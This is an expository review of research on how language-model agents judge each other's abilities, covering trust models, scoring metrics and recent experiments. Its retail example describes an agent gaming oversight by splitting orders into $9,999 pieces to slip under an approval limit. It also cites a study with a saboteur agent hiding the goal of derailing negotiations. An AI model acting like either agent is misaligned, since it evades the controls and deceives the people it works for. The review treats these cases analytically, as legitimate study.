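# How well language-model agents estimate one another's abilities from dialogue

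## What it means for one agent to estimate another

Agents that run on large language models increasingly work in groups, and each has to decide how far to rely on the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary manufacturer whose supply chain runs on four such agents. One forecasts demand, another orders raw materials, and the other two schedule the factory and arrange transport. If the forecasting agent reports that a product line will need 105,000 units, the ordering agent can buy materials for that number, check it (say, by opening the sales report behind it), or make its own forecast. The sensible choice depends largely on how good the forecasting agent is at this sort of forecast. If nobody has told the ordering agent that, it has to judge from what the other agent writes and how earlier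 forecasts turned out.

The ordering agent here is the observer, the agent that forms an estimate of another. The forecasting agent is its partner, a term that includes rivals as well as teammates. Forming an estimate is separate from acting on it, so an observer can judge its partner correctly and still choose badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) takes this distinction from research on trust between people, which separates how able, well-meaning and honest someone seems from the decision to depend on them.

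### What an agent can see of its partner

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, including tools, message channels and some form of memory. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists a profile (the role the agent is to play), memory, planning and action among an agent's main parts. Memory matters most for judging partners. The model works from the text it is currently given, so it can use what it saw of a partner last week only if the software stored that information and includes it again.

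An observer may see a partner's messages, answers to tasks, actions and sometimes its name, but often it sees less. In the maze task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents each hold a map with about half the cells hidden and must agree on every move. Each sees only its own map, the rules and the conversation so far. Agents see even less in the survival game from *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), where a team of four must assemble a password from four puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle. For the others, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself, unless it pays a coin to reveal the puzzle and solves it. Agents therefore discover a partner's mistake indirectly, when endorsements conflict or when someone volunteers a wrong password and dies.

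These experiments also differ in where agents get their knowledge of the partner. Davidson and colleagues' agents have only dialogue. Chen's agents carry a summary of earlier games, so they can draw on recorded outcomes. Chu and Huang state the rules of the partner's performance in the prompt. In one scenario, the prompt gives a 0.70 chance that the partner is in a particular one of two hidden states, separately for each type of job. A model that does well there has shown that it can reason from stated odds and later feedback, but not that it could have worked out the odds from a conversation.

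### Competence, knowledge and intent

One agent can estimate another's competence, knowledge or intent. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of strangers rushing to help a cyclist who has fallen badly in a foreign park. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but no one knows who has first-aid training or who knows the right number to ring. First-aid training bears on competence, which is how likely a partner is to do a given kind of task correctly, while the emergency number is a matter of knowledge. The strangers don't have to estimate intent, which is what a partner is trying to bring about, including any hidden aims, because they all want the same thing.

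The distinctions are useful when something goes wrong, because the right response depends on the cause. If the forecast of 105,000 is wrong, the forecasting agent may be bad at reading sales reports, it may not have received the latest one, or its instructions may reward it for keeping the warehouse full. An observer that blames competence will take over the work. If the agent lacked the latest report, sending it would have been enough. If the agent's instructions skewed the forecast, the observer needs a source that doesn't share that incentive.

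Language models' competence is also narrower than experience with people would suggest. People who are good at physics are usually good at mathematics, but Reid and colleagues warn that language models have "spiky" capabilities, so an agent may write expert code and then fail at a basic web page. An observer that sees a partner succeed at one task therefore learns less about related tasks than it would if the partner were a person.

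Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others in order to predict or influence what they do. Davidson and colleagues take the term from the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who wrote about it in 1978. Estimating competence does not fit neatly under the term, because an observer can predict failure from a count of past failures without attributing any belief to the partner. Researchers also disagree about whether predicting a partner's behaviour is enough for theory of mind, or whether the observer must also adapt its own.

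### Four sources of evidence

An observer may have only a single message to judge from. Davidson and colleagues compare the opening messages of two OpenAI models in the maze task. The model o3 laid out a coordinate system, fixed the starting square and asked for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini did little more than explain its symbols. A careful reader might guess that o3 would coordinate better, and it did. But both models could solve such mazes alone, so the messages would mislead anyone who used them to judge how well each model solves mazes.

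A partner may also say what it can do or how confident it is. This stated ability can differ from its revealed ability, which is what its measured performance shows. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. In its experiment, paired agents made risky decisions together, and what they said about responsibility had little to do with how far they compromised. The experiment did not measure skill, so it does not show how well agents describe their own abilities.

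An observer can also judge a partner by its record, the history of its answers or actions that the observer can see. In the experiments in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model has to pick the most reliable of several peers from past interactions. A record is harder to fake than a self-description, but Chu and Huang point out that success with guidance is weak evidence of what a partner can do alone.

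Intent is the hardest thing to estimate, because helpful behaviour reveals little about it unless the agents' goals conflict. Reid and colleagues imagine two agents at a retailer, one responsible for keeping products in stock and the other for limiting the cash tied up in unsold inventory. When the cash agent delays purchases, the stock agent marks every order "critical". When the cash agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits them into orders of $9,999. By that point, an observer should read "critical" as evidence of the stock agent's goal rather than of urgency.

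### Opponents, strangers and reputations

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey the field, often called opponent modelling because much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess. They define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goals. Their classical example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. Chess programs mostly planned against a faultless opponent instead of using such models, until researchers saw that a program could do better with a model of a real player's weaknesses.

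Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could cooperate with teammates it had never met, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed removing a random member from a team that performs adequately, putting each candidate in the empty place, and comparing the scores. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), this work assumes that the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, that it cannot change its teammates, and that they all share an objective.

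A common method in this field gives the agent a list of "types", each a complete rule for choosing actions, and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) ∝ P(history | type) × P(type)

Suppose a footballer of type A passes in a certain situation 80% of the time, one of type B passes 20% of the time, and the observer initially considers both types equally likely. Seeing one pass raises the probability of type A from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing a second raises it to about 0.94. The method works well if the list of possible types is good, but it still matches a teammate unlike any type on the list to one of them.

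Trust-and-reputation models dropped the assumption of a common objective. Their designers had open networks in mind, where agents with different owners trade services and may cheat. Each observer holds a trust score, a number for how reliable or cooperative a partner is. In Teacy, Patel and colleagues' *TRAVOS* (2006), the score is the estimated probability that the partner will meet its obligations. After m successes and n failures it equals

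(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

so a complete stranger gets 0.5 and a partner with eight successes and two failures gets 0.75. A second number expresses confidence: the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, that confidence is about 0.58 after those ten dealings. After a hundred in the same proportion it is about 0.99. When confidence is too low the observer asks third parties, and it discounts those whose past opinions proved inaccurate.

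The score combines what Teacy and colleagues call "willingness and capability", so a partner that breaks half its contracts out of greed gets the same 0.5 as one that breaks half out of incompetence. That may not matter when choosing a supplier. The trust model does assess a partner separately for each kind of obligation, which suits language models well because their abilities are uneven across tasks.

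*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) had combined more sources: direct experience, the partner's role, reports from witnesses, and references that the partner collects from past clients and presents itself. These references are almost always available, so they are useful to a newcomer that has no other evidence. But a rational agent will present only its best references, and Huynh and colleagues assume that these may overestimate the agent. This is an early form of the gap between stated and revealed ability. In their simulations, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using SPORAS, an older reputation model. All the simulated agents passed on information honestly, so the result does not show how well FIRE would work if some agents lied.

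### What free text changed

Those earlier models received clear evidence. In TRAVOS, each interaction is a 1 or a 0, and the observer knows which. An observer that reads a paragraph from another language model must first decide whether the paragraph is right, and often it could not have answered the question itself. The possible types of agent are also harder to list. Bădică and colleagues contrast older agents, whose programmers gave them explicit beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from a network that nobody can easily inspect.

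Agents from different developers can talk in natural language without first agreeing on a protocol, but their messages may be ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on their mazes without prescribing a message format. In one example, two copies of grok-3 wrote coordinates differently, one giving row and then column, the other column and then row. The mismatch did not show at once because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same in either order. To each copy, the other's reports could look like errors of perception, even though the notation caused part of the trouble.

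Wording can also lead an observer to overestimate an agent. Reid and colleagues note that an agent which states a made-up claim fluently and confidently creates an illusion of competence. A count of successes is not affected by how an agent words its answers. But free text lets an observer ask a partner how it reached an answer, and the older scoring systems had no way to use that information. Davidson and colleagues ask whether agents can recognise which of them is more capable and defer to it.

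Stone and colleagues chose their test teams so that every team could reach a minimum standard, and they gave all members of a team the same goal. An agent that meets another company's agent in conversation cannot assume that the two share a goal or that they can reach a minimum standard together.

### Errors in both directions

In the supply-chain example, the forecasting agent handled seasonal trends and market indicators well but misread a label on a bar chart, taking "10.5K" for "105K". Overestimating the forecasting agent's ability led the ordering agent to pay extra for fast delivery, the scheduling agent to book overtime, and the transport agent to reserve a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states.

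Overestimating or underestimating a partner can lead an observer to a more expensive choice. Suppose that using a wrong forecast costs $100, a check costs $5 and catches every error, and making a correct forecast from scratch costs $30. If the partner is right 95% of the time, accepting a forecast unchecked costs $5 on average, while checking it costs $6.50 because one forecast in twenty needs redoing. An observer that mistakes an 80% accurate partner for a 95% accurate one will accept its forecasts at an average cost of $20, when checking would have cost $11. An observer that mistakes a 95% accurate partner for a 10% accurate one will make every forecast itself, at a cost of $30 instead of $5.

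Chen's survival game gives a measured example of the second error. If no agent volunteers a password, the game eliminates one at random, so endless checking is dangerous. Four of the six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, checked their teammates 60–85% less once one teammate had proved consistently reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7 checks a game, barely fewer than the 6.2 made by a version with no memory of earlier games. Gemini came last in every scenario where that teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen stresses that the ranking depends on this game's payoffs. A harsher penalty for wrong passwords might have favoured cautious models.

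An agent with a good estimate of another's ability still has to decide how much to check. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it, but the test lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of their seven models bought the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it.

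## How accuracy is tested and scored

A needless check does not prove that an observer underrated its partner, so researchers have developed several ways to measure the estimate itself. The main difficulty with all of them is what Reid and colleagues call validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### Asking the observer

The most direct method is to ask a model for the probability that a partner will succeed and compare it with how often the partner does. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) did this with AI agents as partners, using three cybersecurity benchmarks. On two of them, the researchers hid one agent's overall success rate, showed a language model the rates and descriptions of the others, and asked for the missing figure, averaging five answers that each came from a different persona. The estimates were well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage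 points on the usual measure. But the researchers gave the model most of the information it needed, so the result shows that a model can place an agent among known ones from a description, not that it can judge an agent's ability from conversation.

A model will also give a probability when it has little evidence for one. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a task right. Its estimates were consistent across repeated runs, with correlations of about 0.77, but their correlation with what learners actually did was 0.03, or 0.10 when the model was given more context. The estimates were also too high, and the extra context made them even higher.

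Identifying the most reliable partner is less demanding, because the observer needs only a ranking. *Epistemic Context Learning* trains models on this task, with a reward of 1 for naming the right partner and 0 otherwise. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gets a ranking from trust scores instead. In its negotiations, five agents bargain over a project, and one has the secret goal of making the talks fail. After each game, every honest agent scores the other four from 0 to 1, and it detects the saboteur if it gives that agent strictly the lowest score. Random scores would detect the saboteur a quarter of the time. By the fifth game in the main setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 82.5–100% of assessments.

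An observer could pass that test by giving honest partners 0.99 and the saboteur 0.98, so Sarker and colleagues also report the distance between the scores. For Gemini, this distance averaged nearly 0.5 when it chose its own criteria but only 0.15 when it followed a fixed rubric.

Researchers can also ask the observer to predict a partner's next action. This needs no agreed scale of ability, and it gives a result every turn. However, an observer may predict correctly without knowing much about the partner. If a partner cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, an observer that always predicts cooperation will be right 90% of the time. The rules of a game may also make one move obviously best for any player. The test is most informative when two partners in the same position would act differently.

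### Reading the estimate from behaviour

A researcher can watch whether the observer relies on its partner, rather than ask the observer directly. In the survival game described earlier, checking a teammate's work costs a coin, so Chen treats a decision not to check as a bet on the teammate. Chen measures trust as the change from each model's own rate of checking when it has no memory of its teammates, because that rate differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 5.3 checks a game without memory and 2.2 with a consistently reliable teammate. GPT-5.4-mini made only 1.9 without memory, so a comparison of raw counts would make Sonnet look less trusting even though its checks had fallen by more than half.

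Chen also records which teammates each model checks, because a model that had only learned to save coins would check everyone less. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate responsible, compared with 7% without memory. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share stayed at about a quarter, although Opus made more checks overall than it did with a faultless teammate. The counts don't show whether Opus became warier of the whole team or lowered its estimate of one member but responded by checking everyone more.

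Costs make reliance still harder to interpret. Chu and Huang built 36 pairs of situations in which the observer's earlier actions are the same but the evidence about the partner, or the process that produced it, differs. The best action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action in both situations only 86% of the time. In one pair, the cheapest choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and an incentive contract after it failed. Sonnet responded to the evidence but bought too much protection both times, choosing the incentive contract after success and a more protective, guaranteed contract after failure.

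Scoring the choices by expected cost would penalise Sonnet whether it had underrated the partner or overvalued protection. Chu and Huang separated these two errors by giving the models the exact probabilities in 24 other scenarios. Any mistake a model makes there must come from how it uses the probabilities.

### Reversing the record

*Epistemic Context Learning* tests whether an observer uses its partners' records, which the tests so far don't establish. The observer sees five past rounds in which one partner was always right and the other always wrong, followed by a new question with an answer from each. In the reversed version, the partner with the good record gives the wrong answer and the other gives the right one. An observer that trusts the record should do worse in this version, so a fall in accuracy is evidence that the record mattered. In most cases, accuracy fell only a little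 for the two small models in the experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B.

A steady score could mean that the observer was swayed by whichever new answer looked better, or that it solved the problem itself. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers ran a version in which both partners answered wrongly. Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the models were mostly choosing between the answers they were given.

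The reversal test shows whether the record had any influence, but not whether it had the right amount of influence. A partner that is always right is also easy to tell apart from one that is always wrong, so an observer could pass the test and still be unable to distinguish a partner that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

### The scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little until one knows what guessing would achieve. One way to adjust for this is

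(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four partners, guessing names the best one 25% of the time, so an observer that is right 70% of the time gets 0.6.

When the observer accepts or rejects partners, researchers often use precision, recall and their combination, F1:

precision = reliable partners accepted / all partners accepted

recall = reliable partners accepted / all reliable partners

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

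F1 does not count correct rejections. If nine partners in ten are reliable, an observer that accepts everyone gets an F1 of 0.95 without assessing any partner's reliability.

These scores depend on where the observer draws the line between accepting and rejecting. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic"), depends only on the ranking:

AUROC = P(a success has a higher estimate than a failure) + ½ × P(the two estimates are equal)

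A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), 257 forecasts from a test of twelve models had an AUROC of 0.346, so events that the models gave higher probabilities tended to happen less often.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

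Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The score worsens with poor calibration and with poor discrimination, so a bad result does not reveal which is at fault. Researchers often compare it with the score from predicting the overall success rate every time:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the overall rate)

The models in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* had a skill score of −0.124, which is worse than they would have scored by predicting the overall rate every time.

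Expected calibration error, or ECE, concerns calibration alone. The researcher sorts the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between estimate and success rate, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |success rate in bin − mean estimate in bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a lot of data. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) describes its own ECE as noisy where it has only 20 cases, or two per bin on average. Suppose a perfectly calibrated observer gives each of two cases a 50% chance of success. Half the time both will succeed or both will fail, which makes the gap 0.5, so the average gap in that bin is 0.25 when it should be zero.

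*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an observer that always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which cases are likelier to succeed. The low calibration errors in *Scalable Delphi* therefore don't show by themselves that its model can make such distinctions. The model's average error must also be smaller than the error from guessing the other agents' mean, which was 12.3 to 20 points on the paper's benchmarks.

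### A perfect ranking with bad estimates

Suppose four partners are right 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, and an observer estimates their accuracy at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The observer ranks them correctly, but its mean error is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.275. If it relies on anyone it rates above 0.75, it accepts all four, but only the first is actually that accurate. Its precision is therefore 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.4.

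The table compares this observer with one that rates everybody at 0.6, the group's average, and with one that knows the true figures. It assumes each partner answers the same number of questions.

| | Perfect order, estimates too high | 0.6 for everyone | True figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC over single answers | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.294 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
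| Partners accepted above 0.75 | all four | none | the best one |

An observer that knows each partner's true accuracy would get an AUROC of 1 for ranking the partners. Over single answers, its AUROC is only 0.76, because the best partner is sometimes wrong and the worst is sometimes right. The observer can't improve on that without judging which questions each partner finds hard.

The observer that ranks every partner correctly gets a worse Brier score than one that estimates 0.5 every time. Its estimates can be corrected exactly, though, by multiplying each by four and subtracting 2.9. No such formula can correct the observer that estimates 0.6 for everyone. A correct ranking is enough for picking one partner, even if the estimates are left uncorrected, but using uncorrected estimates to decide whether a partner's work needs checking is dangerous.

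### Whether observers act on the estimates they state

All these formulas need a number from the observer, but that number may not be what guides its behaviour. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, July 2025) compared stated trust with behaviour in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each conversation, the same model played both observer and partner.

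They tried to build trust with small talk that the partner generated, with a prewritten friendly conversation, or with an instruction describing the relationship (for example, that the partner was a trusted confidant). They also combined the instruction with small talk. Variations in wording brought the total to 24 versions. They then measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire.** The observer answered 18 questions about the partner's dependability and predictability and about its own faith in the partner. Psychologists designed the original for people in close relationships.
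- **Investment games.** In most of 36 games, the observer chose how much money to give the partner or put into a joint project, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the others it chose whether to cooperate.
- **Persuasion.** The partner argued against the observer's usual answer to 434 disputed yes/no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The researchers counted how often the observer changed its answer. The argument on each question was the same in every version, so any extra persuasion came from the trust-building.

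Building rapport made GPT-4o and Gemini report much more faith in their partner but barely changed DeepSeek's answers. No model rated its partner significantly more dependable. In the investment games, trust-building increased investment mainly for Gemini, and it made DeepSeek invest less when the stakes were high. Every trust-building method made the models easier to persuade, although they were already easy to persuade without it. On the disputed questions, arguments alone changed 36% of GPT-4o's answers, 60% of DeepSeek's and 78% of Gemini's.

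Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the versions that raised one measure also raised the others. The three questionnaire scales correlated positively with one another, as did the three investment budgets and the two persuasion tasks. Correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. Combining the instruction with small talk, for instance, worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. The researchers conclude that asking models how much they trust each other may be deceptive.

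That is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire as a forecast of behaviour, but it doesn't show that observers ignore their own estimates. The correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models. The partner's competence never varied, so the observer had no correct estimate to find. The measures may also concern different qualities, which an observer could sensibly rate differently in the same partner. Handing over money depends on the partner's goodwill, while changing one's mind about whether the moon has an atmosphere depends on the partner's knowledge.

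*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared how much language models trust human experts and algorithms. In mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in each source for 27 tasks. All eight favoured the human experts on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source, with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and asked them to bet $100 on one source. In this test the models tended to choose the algorithm, and the smaller models chose it about 68% of the time even when the human was more accurate.

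The two results rest on different evidence, because the models saw the sources' past performance before betting but not before rating them. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, the newer models mostly bet on the more accurate source, and their ratings no longer favoured humans. Buyl and colleagues tested models closer to those in the original study, so their findings may also be out of date.

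Sarker and colleagues found evidence that agents' behaviour can correspond to the trust they state. Among offers good enough for the voter to accept, agents accepted more from partners they had scored above 0.55 than from partners they had scored below 0.45, by 9 to 40 percentage points depending on the condition. In most conditions, though, the low scores belonged largely to the saboteur, so the voters may have been reacting to its offers and not to the score. In a control where agents had instructions for using trust but were given random scores, agreement did not rise reliably above the level without scores. With the same instructions and their own scores, it rose by up to 23 points. The information in the scores therefore accounted for some of the rise, at least when agents had instructions for using it.

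### How well people judge strangers

A human baseline would help interpret the models' results, but the closest studies disagree. *Intelligence is an illusion* compared first impressions in a social setting with three intelligence tests and found a correlation of 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, concluded that people can detect measured intelligence in videos and live interactions. Even acquaintances, who have far more information, are not very accurate: *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of 0.29 between acquaintances' ratings and measured intelligence.

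If ratings and intelligence both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means picking the more intelligent of two random people about 59% of the time, and a correlation of 0.12 means doing so about 54% of the time. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a better-known correlation of 0.39, from a meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal. It measures how well brief observations predict outcomes such as supervisors' evaluations and patients' compliance, so it is not a baseline for judging ability. Correlations also measure only ranking. A person who overrated everyone's IQ by 20 points would do as well as someone who got every IQ right, so these figures don't measure human calibration.

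*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* tested how well people judge intent from conversation. Participants watched videos of ten-minute conversations among three strangers and guessed who had later defected in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. They did no better than chance, even though they knew what they were looking for. The speakers had not known about the game while they talked, so the conversations may have held few clues.

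## What a single exchange reveals

An observer meeting a partner for the first time has only the partner's writing to go on. It can try to recognise which model wrote the text and use what it already knows about that model. It can also judge the text directly, by asking whether an answer is right or whether a remark shows a gap in understanding.

### Recognising the model

An observer that recognises which model its partner is can estimate the partner's ability from test scores, which developers and independent testers publish for most models. For example, an observer that recognised Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, would have good reason to check its mathematics. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recognise one another from their writing.

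The experiment used nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). A family is the set of models a developer releases under one name. The newest model was OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025. Each model answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, which covered competition mathematics, Python programming, news summaries, general chat, elections and moral dilemmas. An observer then read one question with its answer and chose the answering model's family from a list that also included "Cannot Identify". The observer's instructions listed features to look at, such as how a solution broke up the problem or how formal the wording was.

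Observers identified a partner's model family correctly 33.8% of the time when the partner was released before the observer's training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. Picking one of the five families at random would be right 20% of the time. Choi and colleagues think observers learn a model's style from examples of its output in their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the 33.8% comes from better observers judging a different set of partners. By the release and cutoff dates the paper lists, at most four of the nine partners were old enough for any observer to have seen their output in training. Only o4-mini and the Claude and DeepSeek models had training data recent enough to include any of that output, and DeepSeek and Claude were also the best at recognising other families.

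Identifying a partner's model family gives only a rough idea of its ability, since the GPT family here included both o4-mini and the weaker GPT-4o-mini. When Choi and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which exact model had written a piece of code, it was right 0% to 26% of the time, depending on the partner. When choosing among four size classes, it was right 75% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 15–25% of the time for three other partners. But the researchers list Haiku's size as unknown, so it is unclear which answer they counted as right.

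### Guessing the same name every time

Low F1 scores cast doubt on Choi and colleagues' conclusion that models reliably identify their own family, even though many of the models were more than 90% accurate. On mathematics, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 at recognising GPT solutions, and they did far worse for every other family.

The two figures are compatible if GPT models call almost everything GPT. An observer that always answered "GPT" would recognise every GPT solution, so its accuracy on those solutions would be 100%. Two of the nine partners were GPT models, so two-ninths of its guesses would be right, and its F1 would be

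2 × (2/9) × 1 / (2/9 + 1) ≈ 0.36

An observer could therefore get almost the same score without reading the solutions at all.

As a control, Choi and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, in case observers preferred the letter A. The scores barely changed, so the observers were not favoring a letter. GPT observers scored 0.36 for their own family and 0.07 or less for each of the others, roughly what they would score by always guessing GPT. Claude observers scored 0.41 for Claude and 0.38 for GPT. Guessing at random between those two names would score about 0.31 for each, so the Claude observers had some ability to identify the families, though not much.

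Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested self-recognition more directly with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each then named the author of every text from a list of all ten models. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 always named itself. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts.

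The models also did badly when asked only whether they had written a text themselves. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues.

The researchers could examine written reasoning from four of the models. In it, the models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and credited them with well-written text. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. The models also sometimes treated "mini" or "flash" in a model's name as a sign of lower ability.

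If an observer guesses that an answer came from GPT because it reads well, and then trusts the answer because GPT models are good, the observer has counted the quality of the writing twice, since the guess adds no new evidence.

### Letting the observer ask questions

In those experiments the observer read answers to someone else's questions. Choi and colleagues also let observers chat with a partner for up to three turns, as long as they did not ask outright which model it was. Most observers improved with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. Many of these results use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. When k is large, this measure overstates the observer's practical ability, because an agent deciding whether to trust its partner gets only one guess. Someone choosing at random among the six families in this version would be right at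 least once in ten attempts about 84% of the time.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with newer models in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. Their observer model talks to either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it, and has to say which. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over eight imitators, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%, but GPT-5.4 was right only 55.0% of the time.

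Longer conversations helped some observers but not others. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, kept mistaking Gemini for itself no matter how many turns it had. More than half of the conversations combined questions about style or identity with problems in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. In another test with the three strongest models, the researchers forbade cues from style and identity. Most results held, but some changed, especially with Opus as the observer.

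Some recent models can recognise copies of themselves in conversation. But when a model correctly identifies another agent as not being a copy, that does not establish whether the other agent is more or less capable than itself.

### Telling the observer the name

An observer might still benefit from being told the other model's name. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, one model, the sender, restated a competition mathematics problem and explained how to solve it without giving the answer. A second model, the solver, saw only the explanation and had to return the answer. The sender's instructions either named the solver or called it "another agent".

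The researchers tested four senders and six solvers on 100 problems. Naming the solver raised the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, by up to 10%. It made almost no difference for strong solvers, such as DeepSeek R1, or when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sender.

The sender never read anything the solver wrote, so the experiment shows at most that a model can use a name it is given, not that it can infer ability from dialogue. In Choi and colleagues' examples, o4-mini wrote briefer explanations when it did not know who the solver was. It wrote more for Mistral than for GPT-4o-mini and came close to giving the answer away, which looks like an adjustment to a weak partner. But no condition gave the sender a false name, so even its use of the name is uncertain. If telling the sender that Mistral was DeepSeek R1 had helped just as much, the gain would have come from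 the extra detail, not from knowledge of Mistral.

### Judging whether an answer is right

An observer can judge an answer without knowing who wrote it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked in *Generalized Correctness Models* what makes a model good at this, and in particular whether a model judges its own answers better than another model does.

Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models of about the same size. Both wrote free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and a grader with the answer key marked them. The researchers then trained each model on roughly 10,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it on about 3,500 others. The observer saw both the question and the answer in one version, and in another it had to predict from the question alone whether the partner would get it right.

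| Observer and partner | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judging Llama | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama judging Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen judging Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama judging Qwen | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%. When the answers were hidden, knowing the right one helped less, and the two models predicted Llama's performance about equally well. Llama had no advantage in judging itself in either version.

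The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with an observer that always assumes its partner is right. That observer would be correct about Llama roughly 78% of the time and about Qwen roughly 84% of the time, because those are the models' success rates. Qwen's judgement of Llama clearly beats this baseline, while Llama's judgement of Qwen beats it by about one point. When they see only the question, neither observer beats the baseline, although the AUROC values show that both can still rank questions by how likely the partner is to fail.

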